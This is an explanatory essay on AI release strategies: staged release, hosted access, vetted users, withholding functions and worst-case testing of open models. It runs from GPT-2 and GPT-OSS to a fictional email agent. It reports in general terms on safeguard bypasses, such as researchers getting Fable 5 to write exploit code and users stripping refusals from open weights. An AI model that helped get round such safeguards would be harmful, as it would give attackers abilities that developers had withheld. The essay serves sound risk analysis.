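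In his reply, which Anthropic published a few days later, Dario Amodei accepted more of the letter than the headlines suggested. He wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also did not favour barring American companies from using Chinese open models, because cyber or biological attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

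Amodei objected mainly to the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and their argument about defenders concerned cybersecurity. Amodei's counterexample was biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years. Both could be right about their own example, since a company can install a software patch in a day but vaccinating a country takes much longer.

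Both sides also have money at stake, though that does not make either argument wrong. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and NVIDIA sells chips that open models run on. The investor Bill Gurley suggested that Anthropic's reluctance to sign reflected competition from open models, according to The Next Web.

Testing before release would address irreversibility more directly than anything a host or court can do afterwards, but only if testers first remove the model's safeguards. The reason for removing them comes from a common objection, described by Tech Policy Press, that reviewing an open model's safeguards is pointless because criminals will use a copy without them. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, it measured what the model could do as well as what it would refuse, and the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.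 Amodei's post doesn't specify what result should stop a release, and he and the signatories would probably find that much harder to agree on than the principle of testing.

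## Release options and how to choose among them

The programmer has several options between publishing her whole email agent and publishing nothing. She could release it in stages, run it on her own server, or give it only to people she has checked. She could also publish just the safeguards, or everything except the part that worries her most.

| Option | Harm it reduces | Cost to legitimate users | Can she reverse it? |
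|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Harm that shows up at an early stage, or that defenders use the delay to prevent | Months of waiting | She can cancel later stages but can't recall earlier ones |
| Hosted access | Misuse that she can detect and block | Privacy, and the freedom to change the code | Yes, by closing the service |
| Vetted users | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Everyone outside the group goes without | Yes if she hosts the agent, no if they download it |
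| Safeguards without the capability | Accidents and attacks among people who already run an unsafeguarded agent | Almost nothing | No, but she would rarely want to |
| Dangerous function left out | Misuse or accidents that depend on that function | Some people lose a feature they wanted | She can add the function later but can't take it back after that |

### GPT-2 and staged release

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and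 the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November.

OpenAI used the nine months to gather evidence. It arranged for four research organisations to study the model. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, found that the gains in fooling human readers shrank as the versions got larger. OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but most showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had subsided by May. OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums, though Solaiman and colleagues admit that a government's hackers would have been much harder to observe.

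They wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of later releases. That is less definite than saying in advance what result would keep the largest version private.

Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI had finished its staged release, partly to show that they could. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI accepted that it could no longer keep the full model secret, because motivated people could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already described and released. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the original aim of the staged release as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. Staging did provide some time, but OpenAI didn't fully control how much.

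The access limits at each stage also have to hold until the next stage begins. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose early testers, because testers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. The programmer should therefore be wary of relying only on friends to test her agent.

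She can release the agent in stages based on what it does, though not based on its size. The first version might only label messages, the second might draft replies, and the third might send and delete messages. That would let her learn about accidents while they still do little harm. She would learn much less about thieves, because they don't report their results.

### Hosted access and vetted users

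Hosting a model lets its developer keep control of the safeguards, but Solaiman notes that outsiders can usually do little more than send inputs and read outputs, so they can't study the model in depth.

Hosting is an awkward choice for the email agent. Users would have to give the programmer access to their mail, and anyone who broke into her server could reach all their mailboxes. She probably can't afford a security team to prevent that, as a large company can.

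Checking users in advance works best when combined with hosting. Solaiman calls such checks unreliable for downloads because researchers share files and passwords with colleagues, although the checks still put up a barrier. Unauthorised people can also get into hosted systems, as several reportedly did with the preview version of Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

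On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies. The two differ mainly in how Anthropic handles risky requests. Alongside Fable, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy Fable's abilities into another model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

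Members of the Mythos group get the same model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. A vetted user would then get only the abilities their work requires.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have been affected far more than the average user. Business customers also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests.

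This division works only while the weights stay closed. Fable and Mythos have the same abilities, and the classifiers that separate them run on the provider's side. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, people could run the model without the classifiers and strip out its trained refusals, as they have with other open models. Fable would soon be practically the same as Mythos, and vetting Mythos users would be pointless. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards in the same way.

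Hosting also let Anthropic change Fable after release. On 12 June, Anthropic closed Fable to everyone because of a US ban on access by foreign nationals, which also covered Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the marginal risk from the bypass was close to zero. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check.

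Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if governments recalled models over one narrow bypass, leading developers could hardly release anything.

The government first restored Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cleared it for a small group of defenders on 26 June, in a letter that didn't mention any change for Fable. A few known organisations were presumably easier to approve than millions of unknown users. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more coding requests that are harmless.

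Anthropic could withdraw Fable, repair the safeguard and give every user the repaired version, which Microsoft could not do for the copies of VibeVoice that people had already downloaded. But Fable's users had no say in the withdrawal and no copy to fall back on, so they lost access to the model for nearly three weeks because of a legal order that Anthropic considered mistaken.

The episode didn't discourage this kind of release. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had also been asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

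Anthropic and several other companies have also begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft rates a bypass by how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it requires and how easily others could find it. An open-source developer could use the same criteria to rate a stripped copy. The last two matter especially, because a copy that comes with an installer requires almost no work and is easy to find.

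### Leaving something out

Publishing only the safeguards, or everything except one function, suits a lone developer better because she doesn't have to run a service. The programmer could publish her approval check as an add-on for agents people already use, much as NVIDIA built OpenShell to enforce limits on OpenClaw from outside. A thief would gain nothing from it, and her argument would no longer depend on persuading users to switch agents. But she would have to keep the add-on working as other developers changed their agents, and LibreSSL lost users over that kind of incompatibility. Cautious people might also run an agent they would have avoided without a good safeguard.

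Leaving out a function works best when attackers need it, most users don't, and it is hard to rebuild. Few functions meet all three conditions. In the email agent, permanent deletion is the easiest to give up. The agent could move unwanted mail to a folder that empties after 30 days, which would barely inconvenience an office worker. If Summer Yue's agent had worked this way, she could have recovered her messages.

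It would not stop a thief, because a thief wants to read the mail. The thief needs the search function most, and the office worker needs it too. Microsoft had an easier choice with its later voice model, because many people who want a synthetic voice don't need it to sound like a particular person.

### Judging an open release by its stripped form

A developer can't stop people from removing the safeguards from an open model, so she should judge the release by what the model can do without them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often a model refused harmful requests. Those figures describe only the version the developer published. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another, equally capable, refuses half, both are equally useful to an attacker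 once their safeguards are removed.

In the worst case, the attacker may also make the model more capable than the original. Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to estimate how much a skilled attacker could add to the model's abilities, and how capable it could become compared with models already available.

To test the larger GPT-OSS model, OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then made private versions of the model that no longer refused requests and had extra training in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology,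 a model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Area | Altered GPT-OSS compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the rest | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin |
| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access |
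| Cybersecurity | Worse or no better | Not compared |

The extra training did little to improve cybersecurity performance. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, and training on security problems didn't fix them. On most of the biology tests, some existing open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered GPT-OSS. OpenAI released the model after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered versions fell short of High, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

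Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other open models the same extra training as GPT-OSS, so their comparison probably exaggerates how much GPT-OSS added to what was already available. Other limits could have made GPT-OSS look safer than it was. The team used simple harnesses and fairly small training sets, and most of the tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones. The scores were also noisy, sometimes by several points.

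The simple harnesses now look like the most serious limit. In 2026, several people got much better results from cheap models by improving the code around them. Anyone who downloaded GPT-OSS in 2025 can connect it to a harness written a year later, and OpenAI can't undo the release. A worst-case test should therefore allow for tools that don't exist yet, perhaps by requiring a wide margin below the danger level.

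OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology material in GPT-OSS's training data, but this seems to have achieved little. When Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-OSS with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut, GPT-OSS did about as well on biology as its general ability predicted. The much stricter filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested did remove knowledge, so a developer who relies on leaving material out should check that the model has actually lost the ability.

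Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, because a series of small increases can raise the baseline to a dangerous level.

Few developers could afford to repeat their test on a large model, but the programmer can make a copy of her own agent without safeguards in an afternoon and run it on a made-up mailbox.

### Tiers

Özcan and colleagues want the whole industry to follow a common procedure. They finished *Beyond the Binary* in July 2025, just before GPT-OSS came out, and republished it in February 2026. Under their proposal, the stronger the evidence that a model was safe, the more openly its developer could release it. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, under security rules like those of medical databases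 such as UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. If no arrangement made a model safe, its developer wouldn't release it. Government bodies such as Britain's AISI would lead work on thresholds and tests.

One objection is that tiers take too long to agree on. Özcan and colleagues themselves call formal international standards "sluggish" and suggest that government institutes publish interim ones. Even those would have to appear quickly, because when open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a standard that takes two years to agree on will describe models that few people still use.

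Tiered access could also favour large firms, because checking researchers, monitoring and running sandboxes all cost money. Özcan and colleagues say that developers committed to openness should be prepared to invest in these measures, but OpenAI can do that more easily than a university group. Publicly funded testing and exemptions for models far below the threshold would reduce the difference, though neither would fully address Solaiman's concern that whoever decides on access gains power over everyone else.

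The hardest objection is that other developers may ignore the tiers. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general tests. Those tests don't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. But the example shows that one company's caution doesn't make other companies cautious. A tier that only some developers respect may still give defenders some extra time.

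Solaiman distrusts gated downloads because one researcher who shares the weights can make the model permanently available to everyone. A sandbox is safer for the most dangerous models, though researchers can do less with it.

### Five questions for the email agent

The programmer can decide without waiting for an industry standard. She should first ask what each kind of user can already do, then find out what the model can do with its safeguards removed and who would gain from that. Next, she can look for something to withhold without losing much. Finally, she should write down what finding would stop the next stage of the release, before she has users who would be disappointed by a delay.

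Suppose she has two designs. The first is the familiar agent that sorts newsletters in one mailbox. The second adds a search component that she spent four months building for law firms, which sometimes have to look through thousands of employees' mailboxes for evidence. All the numbers below are invented.

| Question | Newsletter agent | Agent with bulk search |
|---|---|---|
| What is the baseline for each kind of user? | Office workers and thieves can both install similar agents in minutes | Law firms can buy a hosted service; thieves have only slow, unreliable tools |
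| What can the stripped version do? | It finds 61 of 100 bank details hidden in a test mailbox; the best free agent finds 60 | It finds 95, and searches 1,000 mailboxes in an hour |
| Who gains? | 6,000 switchers, 10,000 new users and one added thief | The same users, 40 law firms and 30 added thieves |
| What can she withhold cheaply? | Permanent deletion | The search component |
| What finding would stop the next stage? | More than a fifth of new users turn off the safeguards | The stripped version's test result already has |

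The answers for the newsletter agent favour release. In the earlier harm calculation, which had the same numbers of switchers and new users and the safeguards off for 5% of new users, release reduced harm by 24 units a year. The extra thief adds 10 units, so release should still reduce harm by 14 units a year.

That margin is small and depends on how many new users keep the safeguards on. If *f* is the share of new users who run the agent without them, the total is −18 + 80*f*, which reaches zero at 22.5%. The limit of a fifth comes from this threshold. If a quarter of new users turned the safeguards off, publication would increase harm by 2 units.

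She can check the figure before she publishes. First she gives the code to a dozen security researchers she doesn't know. If they find nothing serious, she lends the agent to 500 volunteers who agree to report their settings. If 150 of them have turned off the approval check after two months, she stops and redesigns it. If only 30 have, she publishes. Volunteers are probably more careful than the people who download the agent later, so she might set a stricter limit, such as 15%.

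She should also ask the volunteers what they used before. If 5% of new users turn the safeguards off, publication reduces harm only while there are fewer than about 2.6 new users for every switcher. If 400 of the 500 volunteers had never run an agent, the ratio would be four to one, and she would have to reconsider even if nearly everyone kept the check on.

The answers count against releasing the agent with bulk search. If each of the 30 added thieves does 20 units of harm, they add 600 units. The benefit from ordinary users lowers the sum only to +576. She could justify publication only if defenders used the agent to prevent more than 576 units of harm, and nothing in the law firms' work suggests that they would.

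She can still publish the newsletter agent without the search component. An office worker with one mailbox won't miss it, and a thief would need months and some skill to build his own. The law firms could get it through a hosted service that checks who they are and whether they are authorized to search the mailboxes. If she can't run one safely, she could license the component to the company that already does.

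Her answer about the component could change if someone else publishes one that is as good and as easy to install. She should then go through the questions again with the new baseline.
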